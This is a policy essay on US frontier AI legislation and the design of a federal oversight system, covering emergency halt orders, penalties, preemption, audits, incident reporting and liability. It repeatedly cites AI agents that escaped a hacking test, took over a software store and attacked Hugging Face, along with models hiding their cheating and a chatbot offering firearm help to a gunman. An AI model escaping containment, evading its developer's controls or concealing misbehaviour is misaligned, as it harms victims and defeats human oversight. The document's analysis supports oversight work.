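Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, but the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack.

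The procedure has two stages:

- A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings based on the facts at that time.

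The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It generally could not challenge a provisional order until a final order followed, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days in June, so a provisional order of similar length under the FRONTIER Act could end before a judge examined the evidence.

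The bill would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had. Commerce would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and tell congressional committees within three days. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the section by giving another reason, such as espionage or ordinary export policy, and a court would then have to decide how much the catastrophic risk had influenced the decision. No order could recall weights that a developer had already published.

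### Civil and criminal penalties

Most violations would carry civil penalties. A developer that broke the reporting or audit rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A failure to register would cost $10,000 a day. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who signed up to receive the reports.

The daily count makes a large difference. California alleges that OpenAI left 53 losses of control out of its public account. If each of these had been reportable and the company had concealed each for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be

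53 × 30 × $1 million = $1.59 billion.

The same incidents could cost at most $53 million under California's own law.

Violating an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and it is the only violation the bill makes a crime. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully directed someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the model hurt anyone, and an executive who had received a written order would struggle to claim ignorance of it. A developer that lied to the Under Secretary in a report could also be charged under existing false-statements law.

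The bill therefore reserves prison mainly for people who disobey the government after a warning. It does not make it a crime to release a dangerous model carelessly. Its safety rules concern only catastrophes, so it does not address a chatbot that contributes to one or two deaths. The Florida State shooting would remain a matter for existing law or a separate chatbot bill, such as the GUARD Act.

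The July bill also omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could use the confidential reporting channel, which is open to the public, but the bill would not prevent the company from firing that employee.

### Section 9(b)

In return for these duties, the sponsors offered developers relief from some state laws. Section 9(b) of the July bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft, the ban has no end date.

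The clause is narrower, though. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the clause's targets as closely related frontier laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois. According to a release from Trahan's office, the narrowing won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose main objection had been to the broader version.

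Litigants could dispute the meaning of "new." It might cover any duty beyond what other law already requires, including those in California's 2025 statute, or only duties that a state creates after Congress acts. The sponsors' summary supports the first reading, but a state could argue for the second, and many judges give more weight to a law's text than to its sponsors' explanations.

The bill could also create a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 has no delayed start, so its ban would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports. In the meantime, California would lose its power to require frameworks or incident reports. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the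 matching federal one begins.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not published the bill's text (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

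The two versions would affect state law roughly as follows.

| State law | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Displaced | Probably displaced, because 72 hours is stricter |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Displaced | Depends on which audit protects the public better |
| A future state duty to report near misses that federal law leaves out | Barred | Allowed |
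| California's protection for employees who report dangers | Probably survives, since it is outside the three areas | Survives |
| Consumer-protection suits and homicide charges under general law | Survive | Survive |

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that a floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is higher than the federal $1 million, but the federal penalty grows every day. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole statutes or individual provisions, and until it did, developers might not know which rules they had to follow. Congress could reduce the problem by naming an agency to make the comparison, or by stating that a developer must obey both laws unless that is impossible.

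### One national rule or many

In a July announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". A frontier model is the same product in every state, and the risks the bill covers cross state lines. Several sets of audits and reports on one model would take up safety staff's time without necessarily making anyone safer. A national law would also protect people in the many states that have no frontier AI law.

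Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a broader version of this argument at a Washington conference on December 1. He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do so, and that such conflicts burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These problems are real, but Section 9(b) would not solve them, because it leaves state rules on minors in place and very few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations.

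The same mismatch affects the association's estimate of $600 billion in federal savings. The total depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI and how much more productive they would become. The estimate also predates July's FRONTIER Act by eight months and concerns state AI laws in general. The analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, while the act targets three frontier statutes and others like them. The estimate is therefore not evidence that the act's narrower ban would save anything close to $600 billion.

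For now, those three statutes are also similar enough that a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. The case for a national rule would strengthen if many more states passed frontier AI laws with conflicting definitions or separate audits.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, defended the states at the same conference. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and keep matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, but Section 9(b) would bar his own bill on safety plans and incident reports, which he plans to reintroduce. He said of a three-year ban on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI", a point that applies with more force to a permanent ban.

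Events in the summer of 2026 provide the strongest support for Fiefia's position. California had to define a reportable incident before anyone had seen hundreds of agents attack another company, and its definition turned out to be too narrow. A legislature that meets every year can correct such a mistake fairly quickly. Congress has usually been much slower, and under the July bill no state could act in the meantime. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. If the federal law were that strong, companies would have one main standard to follow even without a ban on stricter state laws.

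Trahan's floor is the better design for safety because it lets states make up for a weak federal rule. But it also weakens the bargain that won the bill Republican support, since developers would have to accept new federal duties and an emergency power over their products without any assurance that states would stop adding requirements.

### Other proposals in the House and Senate

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

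The bill would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast notes, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and OpenAI had never released the main model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has neither limit.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part, but the bill sets no score that the model has to reach. A developer that broke the rule would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill includes no prison term.

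Hawley has also joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a similar bill by Trahan, the CLAIM Act. Both bills would help victims recover their losses, but they depend on victims being willing to sue, and Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing.

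The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Ro Khanna of California, a co-sponsor of that bill, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act with the most extensive criminal provisions of any of these proposals. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards existed, and would punish employees who released an unauthorized system or disabled its technical safeguards. It would also make deploying a model that destroys a civilian population a "crime against humanity".

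The provisions on employees are the more practical part of Khanna's plan. A prosecutor could prove that an engineer switched off a required safeguard without also proving that this caused a death, but regulators would first have to specify which safeguards were required and which systems they had authorized. The crime against humanity would apply only after a very large disaster that the threat of punishment had failed to prevent.

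Other members had not yet turned their plans into bills. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework that would require prompt reports of lost control and failed safeguards. On November 19, the same day as Trahan's revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a broader House bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, like Fiefia, is a Utah Republican who supports safety rules for AI.

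### The November elections and the president's veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than the safety of frontier models.

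Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but neither chamber appears to have voted on it or any other frontier safety bill by early December. Lieu wanted to pass his kill-switch bill before the session ended. The AI measures with the most momentum in those weeks were restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which House leaders of both parties wanted to add to the yearly defense bill. These restrictions would limit who can buy the chips and would impose no safety duties on American developers.

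Democrats will control the committees and the House agenda in January, but they cannot enact a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber must override his veto. With everyone present, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for it, they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

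President Trump has resisted anything that could hold back the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But he signed the Take It Down Act, and in March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would displace state laws. The July version of Section 9(b) offers part of what the White House requested, and the November version offers much less. Politico reported that Trahan might advance the revision without Obernolte. A House with 259 Democrats could pass it that way, but a veto would then be more likely, and an override would need votes from Obernolte's fellow Republicans.

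## What a comprehensive federal system would contain

A comprehensive federal law would have to cover both a chatbot that contributes to one or two deaths, which the FRONTIER Act would leave out, and an agent that breaks into a server, which the GUARD Act would leave out. Most of the parts of such a law already exist in bills, state laws or the rules for other dangerous industries. The disputes are mainly about how much power to give the government and whether it would use that power well.

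### Which companies the law covers

Existing state laws apply to a developer once it trains a model above a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes a threshold based on the company's spending instead. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules would apply to the whole company, including its security, its hiring and any model it uses only internally.

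They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Compute is also hard to count. Developers restart failed training runs and use one model to write training data for another, and two states could disagree about whether to include that computation. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that public data do not confirm whether the research model behind most of the July break-in was above or below the threshold.

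Regulating the company is better than regulating only models with proven dangerous abilities, because the narrower law would tempt developers to escape it by not testing for those abilities. Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model creates, such as a foreign spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the monitoring system.

A company might try to evade the threshold by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that splitting the budget would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good answer to the possibility that cheap models from small developers might become able to help someone build a biological weapon. A law could partly address this by covering any company that meets either a spending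 test or a compute test, although the compute test would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

Neither test suits consumer chatbots, since a small company can build a popular companion app on a model it did not train. A comprehensive law would need separate duties for chatbot services above a certain number of users. Legislators would have to keep those duties narrow. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill under which an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

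### Safety standards and who writes them

Congress is too slow to write technical standards itself, but it could list the subjects they must cover and let an agency set the minimum for each, as the FRONTIER Act would do for catastrophic risks. The list might include the isolation of test environments, the security of model weights, and responses to users who threaten violence. A standard for testing an agent's hacking ability could require software that stops the test as soon as the agent reaches an outside network, and a named manager's approval before any restart.

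Some useful standards have little to do with AI. In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Erie Meyer (2026), former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, proposes that companies name the people responsible for each product launch, tie executives' pay to safety, and recall faulty products. She would also require a company that withdraws a model for harmfully flattering users to notify each user and tell them which messages came from that model.

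Detailed rules could soon be out of date, as critics of the animal-testing rule for drugs would expect. An agency can reduce this risk by letting each standard expire after two years unless the agency renews it, and by accepting other methods that work equally well. The FAA accepts alternatives when a manufacturer shows that an unusual design gives an equivalent level of safety. But somebody at the agency has to understand the design well enough to judge it, and the FAA failed to do this with the 737 MAX.

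### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission to release a model, and perhaps to train one. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency with this power to a Senate committee in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included a version of the idea in a September 2026 essay. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he wants the United States and China to agree to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended).

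Ion Stoica (2026) objects in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that nobody can test a general-purpose system for every task, tool and setting it will encounter. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, would rely mainly on continuous independent assessment after release. He also co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he may have a commercial interest in such assessment.

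He shows that a test cannot prove a model safe, but it can still reveal that a model is dangerous. His comparison to driving and medicine, which he says society governs well, also supports some control beforehand, because both require a license.

Delay is a more serious problem. If a model stays competitive for a year, a 60-day review uses up about a sixth of its commercial life, while a drug can sell for decades. Approval at release would also not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. A better design might require a company to have a license to run dangerous tests at any stage of a model's development, and to file a short notice before each major release. The agency would hold a release for full review only if the notice revealed a specific danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not endorse any particular set of rules, place nuclear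 regulation at the strict end of the range, with site licenses, constant inspection and security clearances. Congress could move toward nuclear-style regulation later if evidence of danger grew.

### Independent audits

Auditors would examine a developer's records and systems at least once a year and judge whether its safeguards meet the standards and whether it keeps its own promises. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. The usual objection is that a company will choose and pay an auditor who gives it a favorable report.

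An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows both the problem and a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories reduced their pollution.

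Congress could copy each of these features. Frontier audits are harder to check, though, because a judgment about a test environment can't be repeated as easily as a measurement of smoke. The agency would need its own experts to redo a sample of the audits.

### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois already require reports of some incidents, but California's definition probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California list events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's evasion of its developer's controls, and require developers to report them whether or not harm results. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways to detect incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting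 by failing to look. A federal law could adopt the same terms.

Wei and Heim also count near misses in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and these may be especially informative now. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, argues that today's misbehaving models hide their cheating badly, and that this results from how developers train them and may not last.

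A single national office would receive the reports. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones from individuals and the public. Victims' reports matter because a victim often cannot identify the attacker. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* recounts that Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible for the attack on it until OpenAI confirmed it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a hacked company has the same duties to report a breach whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. If developers reported escapes to the same office,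 it could match their reports with those from victims.

Companies fear that their reports will help people sue them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, gives this as a reason businesses have contributed so little to it. Aviation has a partial solution. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer from civil fines for an escape that it promptly reported, but would not protect one that hid an escape or caused it deliberately.

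To avoid overwhelming the office with reports, the law could require a full report within 72 hours only when an agent leaves its developer's systems or takes control of security functions. It could allow monthly totals for minor rule-breaking inside a test.

### An accident-investigation board

Companies choose what to put in their reports, so someone has to check them. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a Guardian article in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who examined the July attack had OpenAI's consent.

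The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transportation, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Because it cannot fine anyone or write rules, it is free to blame the regulator in a way that the regulator itself is not. Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist its conclusions.

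Developers would worry about trade secrets and about several agencies investigating them at once. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information, limiting each investigation to the incident that triggered it, and giving one agency priority. Possible prosecution is a harder problem because an engineer who may face charges can refuse to answer investigators under the Fifth Amendment, although a company cannot use that right to withhold its records. The attorney general can take over a transportation accident investigation if an intentional crime may have caused the accident. An AI board could follow the same rule and otherwise promise employees that prosecutors would not use their interviews against them.

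### Protection for employees

Employees may know about a danger months before any auditor does. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from punishing employees who report AI security flaws or serious public dangers, even if no law has been broken. A worker fired for reporting could win the job back, along with double the lost pay.

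Companies object that disgruntled employees could leak valuable secrets. The law could protect reports to the government, Congress and a designated person inside the company, but not the publication of model weights or security details. It could also reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. That share might be too generous for frontier AI, where a daily penalty can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so Congress would probably want a cap.

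Employees could also help keep reports honest. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a technical employee who worked on a risk assessment should vouch for the summary before the company sends it to the state. If Congress required that person's signature, companies would find it harder to let lawyers remove bad news, and prosecutors would know whom to question.

### Authority to halt training or deployment

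Mine-safety inspectors who find an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, while federal inspectors at other workplaces generally have to ask a judge for an order. An AI agent that has escaped a hacking test is more like the danger in a mine, because it can do much of its damage before a hearing begins. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Amodei would go further and let the United States and China jointly pause all AI development if the risks became too high.

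The power to intervene should come in degrees, so that an official could order a company to disconnect one test, stop training one model, limit a released model to trusted users, or withdraw it completely. Withdrawing a popular model should require much stronger evidence than ending a test, because withdrawal could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, while ending a test inconveniences one research team.

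Political abuse of this power is a real danger, especially after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would limit the power to imminent catastrophes but postpone most court review until after a provisional order. A comprehensive law could instead give the developer a hearing before a judge within about a week, while the order stayed in force. The judge would review any secret evidence in a closed session. An official could still act in bad faith, but the hearing would limit the damage to days.

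### From advice to prosecution

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the Yale law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known model for combining these powers. Enforcement is a pyramid in which the regulator starts at the wide base with advice, moves up to harsher measures only if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

They argue that companies obey the law for different reasons. A regulator that immediately punishes every company wastes money and antagonizes those willing to comply, but if it never punishes, it invites the others to exploit it. Advice works because companies know that penalties will follow if they refuse it.

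| Level | What the authority does | Why it would move up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the standards and comments on a planned test | The developer ignores the advice and breaks a rule |
| Warning | Describes the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it | The deadline passes |
| Civil penalty | Fines the company for each day of violation | The company pays and carries on |
| Suspension | Stops a test or model, or withdraws a license | The company defies the order or has lied |
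| Prosecution | Refers the company and the people responsible to the Justice Department | |

In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, criminal penalties rank below suspending or revoking a license, because closing a business usually hurts it more than a fine. But for frontier AI there is a good reason to put prosecution last. An official may have to stop a dangerous test within hours on incomplete evidence, whereas prosecutors need months and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

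Escalating sanctions step by step suits a company that repeatedly breaks small rules, but the authority must be able to skip to suspension after an escape, because even the first one could cause a disaster. Regulators may also become friendly with the companies they see every week and never go beyond the mildest measures. Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering this by giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to bring cases themselves. Security concerns would rule out much of that here, but state attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue when the federal authority did not.

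### The offenses at the top

The crimes that fit best at the top of the pyramid are those a company commits in its dealings with the regulator. These would be much easier to prove than a charge that OpenAI aided the Florida State murders.

| Charge | Act | State of mind | Link to a death or other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding a murder | Help or encouragement that reached the killer | Intent that the killing take place | The help must have had some effect on the crime |
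| False statement to the regulator | An untrue statement about something important | Knowledge that it was untrue | None |
| Hiding an incident | Failure to file a required report | Knowledge of the incident and a decision to withhold it | None |
| Defying a halt order | Continuing after the order | Knowledge of the order and a decision to disobey it | None |

Most of the evidence for the regulatory offenses would be on file, including the report, the deadline, the order and the signer's name. The defendant's state of mind would concern a fact about the company's own conduct, not a crime that someone else was planning.

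Federal prosecutors have already used an offense of this kind under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires companies to report dangerous defects promptly. In 2023 a jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives of failing to report that their company's dehumidifiers were catching fire, and a judge later sentenced each to more than three years in prison. They were the first individuals convicted under that provision, decades after Congress wrote it, so prosecutors may rarely use even a convenient offense.

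Requiring executives to sign certifications does not guarantee convictions either. After the Enron scandal, Congress made it a crime for chief executives to certify false financial reports. The first chief executive to stand trial on this charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company whose accounts contained a huge fraud. His lawyers blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

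These offenses also punish lying and disobedience but do not cover dangerous carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to amend the federal hacking law to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through their AI agents. That offense would apply even to a company that had hidden nothing, but prosecutors would again have to argue about how much risk was unreasonable.

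### Private governance instead of a regulator

Many supporters of AI safety rules doubt that a government agency could run this system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most developed case against a central regulator. Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, expects regulated companies to influence an agency that depends on their expertise. He is at least as worried that people in other industries, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, could press a single powerful regulator to protect their jobs, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

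He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with low funding and old computers despite bipartisan support. Government agencies also adopt new technology slowly, and he thinks supervising advanced AI will require them to use it.

Ball instead proposes that a public commission license several private bodies, each with its own standards. Developers could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, they would be protected from injury suits over users' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license and every developer it had certified would lose the protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

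Competition could produce better tests than one agency would, and specialists might prefer a private salary. But the plan is voluntary, so a reckless company could decline to take part. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a license if that would expose careful developers to suits along with the careless one. The protection from suits would not cover a model that escaped from a company's own test. Ball leaves such cases to ordinary tort law, so his private bodies would have limited leverage over the kind of failure that happened in July.

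Ball's criticisms can still improve the design of a public system. Congress can limit the agency to deaths, serious injuries, intrusions and catastrophic risks, which would give other professions little to lobby for. It can fund the agency with fees from developers, as it does for much of nuclear regulation, although an agency that depends on fees may become reluctant to lose a developer that pays them. Ball himself notes that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired people with the necessary expertise. Private bodies could do most of the auditing while the government kept the powers to investigate, halt and punish.

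### Strict liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely more on courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator has thought of.

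No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so Weil would charge for that risk in smaller cases. A court that heard a case about a lesser accident would add punitive damages for the disaster that the same conduct could have caused. Suppose that a testing practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the practice also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in a successful suit, the court would add

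$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion.

The company would then expect to pay $100 million for the catastrophic risk, which equals the expected loss. Weil would also require insurance, so that a company could not ignore awards larger than its assets. Insurers would have reason to inspect the company's safeguards and charge more if they were weak.

The formula depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If a jury put it at 1 in 1,000, the award would rise to $10 billion. Ball adds that judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, and that only about half of the money in injury cases reaches the victims. He also points to the 1980s, when unpredictable awards left vaccine makers and day-care centers unable to afford or even find insurance. Weil's supporters can reply that a regulator deciding whether to stop a model has to make the same uncertain estimate, with less of its own money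 at stake than an insurer.

Weil's plan also works only if someone sues. Hugging Face had a strong claim to compensation but showed little interest in suing, so a court would have had no case in which to add the billion dollars. Strict liability therefore works better as an addition to reporting and investigation than as a replacement. Nuclear power is governed by a similar combination. Since 1957 federal law has required reactor owners to have insurance or similar financial protection, but they still need a license.

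### The European Union's experience

The EU AI Act already gives one regulator, the European Commission, many of these powers over frontier developers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The act creates no prison sentences. By early December 2026, no fine against a frontier developer appears to have been made public, so the experience so far is mainly with reporting. The Institute for Law & AI says that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face but did not report that its agents had earlier flooded RubyGems with malicious packages. The act defines a serious incident by deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm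 to property or the environment, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind the courts. The act may also not cover models that stay inside the company. The Hugging Face attack was probably reportable because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident. An American law would avoid both problems if it listed intrusions by agents as serious incidents and covered internal models.

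### A chatbot that a gunman consulted

If these rules had been in force before the Florida State shooting, they would have applied to OpenAI at four points.

| Stage | Duty | What the authority would learn | Harm that could still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test long conversations in which a user reveals violent plans, and report the results | How often the model gives tactical help | A user who hides his plans gets ordinary answers |
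| Months of use | Detect warning signs, have a person review the serious ones and tell the police about credible threats | How many conversations the company flagged, reviewed and referred | Reviewers miss an ambiguous case |
| The final hours | Refuse tactical help and send an urgent alert | Possibly nothing until afterward | The police arrive too late, or the user finds the facts elsewhere |
| After the shooting | Report it, preserve the records and admit investigators | What the model wrote and which rules the staff followed | The deaths have already happened |

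The test before release might have made the most difference. According to Meyer, ChatGPT offered during the conversation to recommend a firearm or ammunition. A model should not make that offer to someone who has been asking about school shootings, and a test could detect a model that does. But the gunman had access to a weapon at home, so a refusal might not have saved anyone.

Detecting dangerous users is much less reliable because they are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users would flag 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous. If the company sent every name to the police, they would struggle to find the real threats, and many private conversations would be exposed. Human reviewers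 would have to narrow the list, and the law would need to define how serious and specific a threat must be before they call the police.

A reporting duty would probably have helped more in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already identified the account. Meyer, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that alarmed employees had recommended intervening. If the law had set a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's own, the police might have visited the user about eight months before the attack, though they might still have found no grounds to act.

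Nothing public about the Florida case suggests an offense at the top of the pyramid. OpenAI would have committed one if, for example, it had certified that ChatGPT refused to give tactical help when its own tests showed the opposite. Prosecutors could then charge the false report without proving that it caused the shooting.

### An agent that breaks out of a test

OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident contain several warnings, so the authority would have had more chances to act.

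| Stage | Duty | What the authority would learn | Harm that could still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Get a license for hacking tests and have an auditor check the isolation | The test plan and any weakness the auditor found | Agents escape through a flaw that nobody knows about |
| May 26, when a team had seen forbidden internet access | Report the near miss by May 29 | That isolated agents could communicate and reach the internet | The authority fails to see what the report means |
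| July 5, when staff discovered the takeover of a software store | Stop the tests, report by July 8 and get consent before restarting | What the agents had seized and how OpenAI proposed to stop them | The authority approves a repair that is too weak |
| July 11 to 13, during the attack | Shut the agents down automatically and warn the victim | Whose agents they were | The agents steal passwords before the shutdown |
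| After the attack | Preserve the logs and admit investigators | Why the safeguards and the staff's responses failed | Other developers repeat the mistake before they receive an alert |

The license alone might not have prevented the escape. Lawfare reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which an auditor could easily have missed. The automatic shutdown is more promising because it does not require anyone to predict how agents will escape. OpenAI concedes that its commercial monitoring would have caught the attack.

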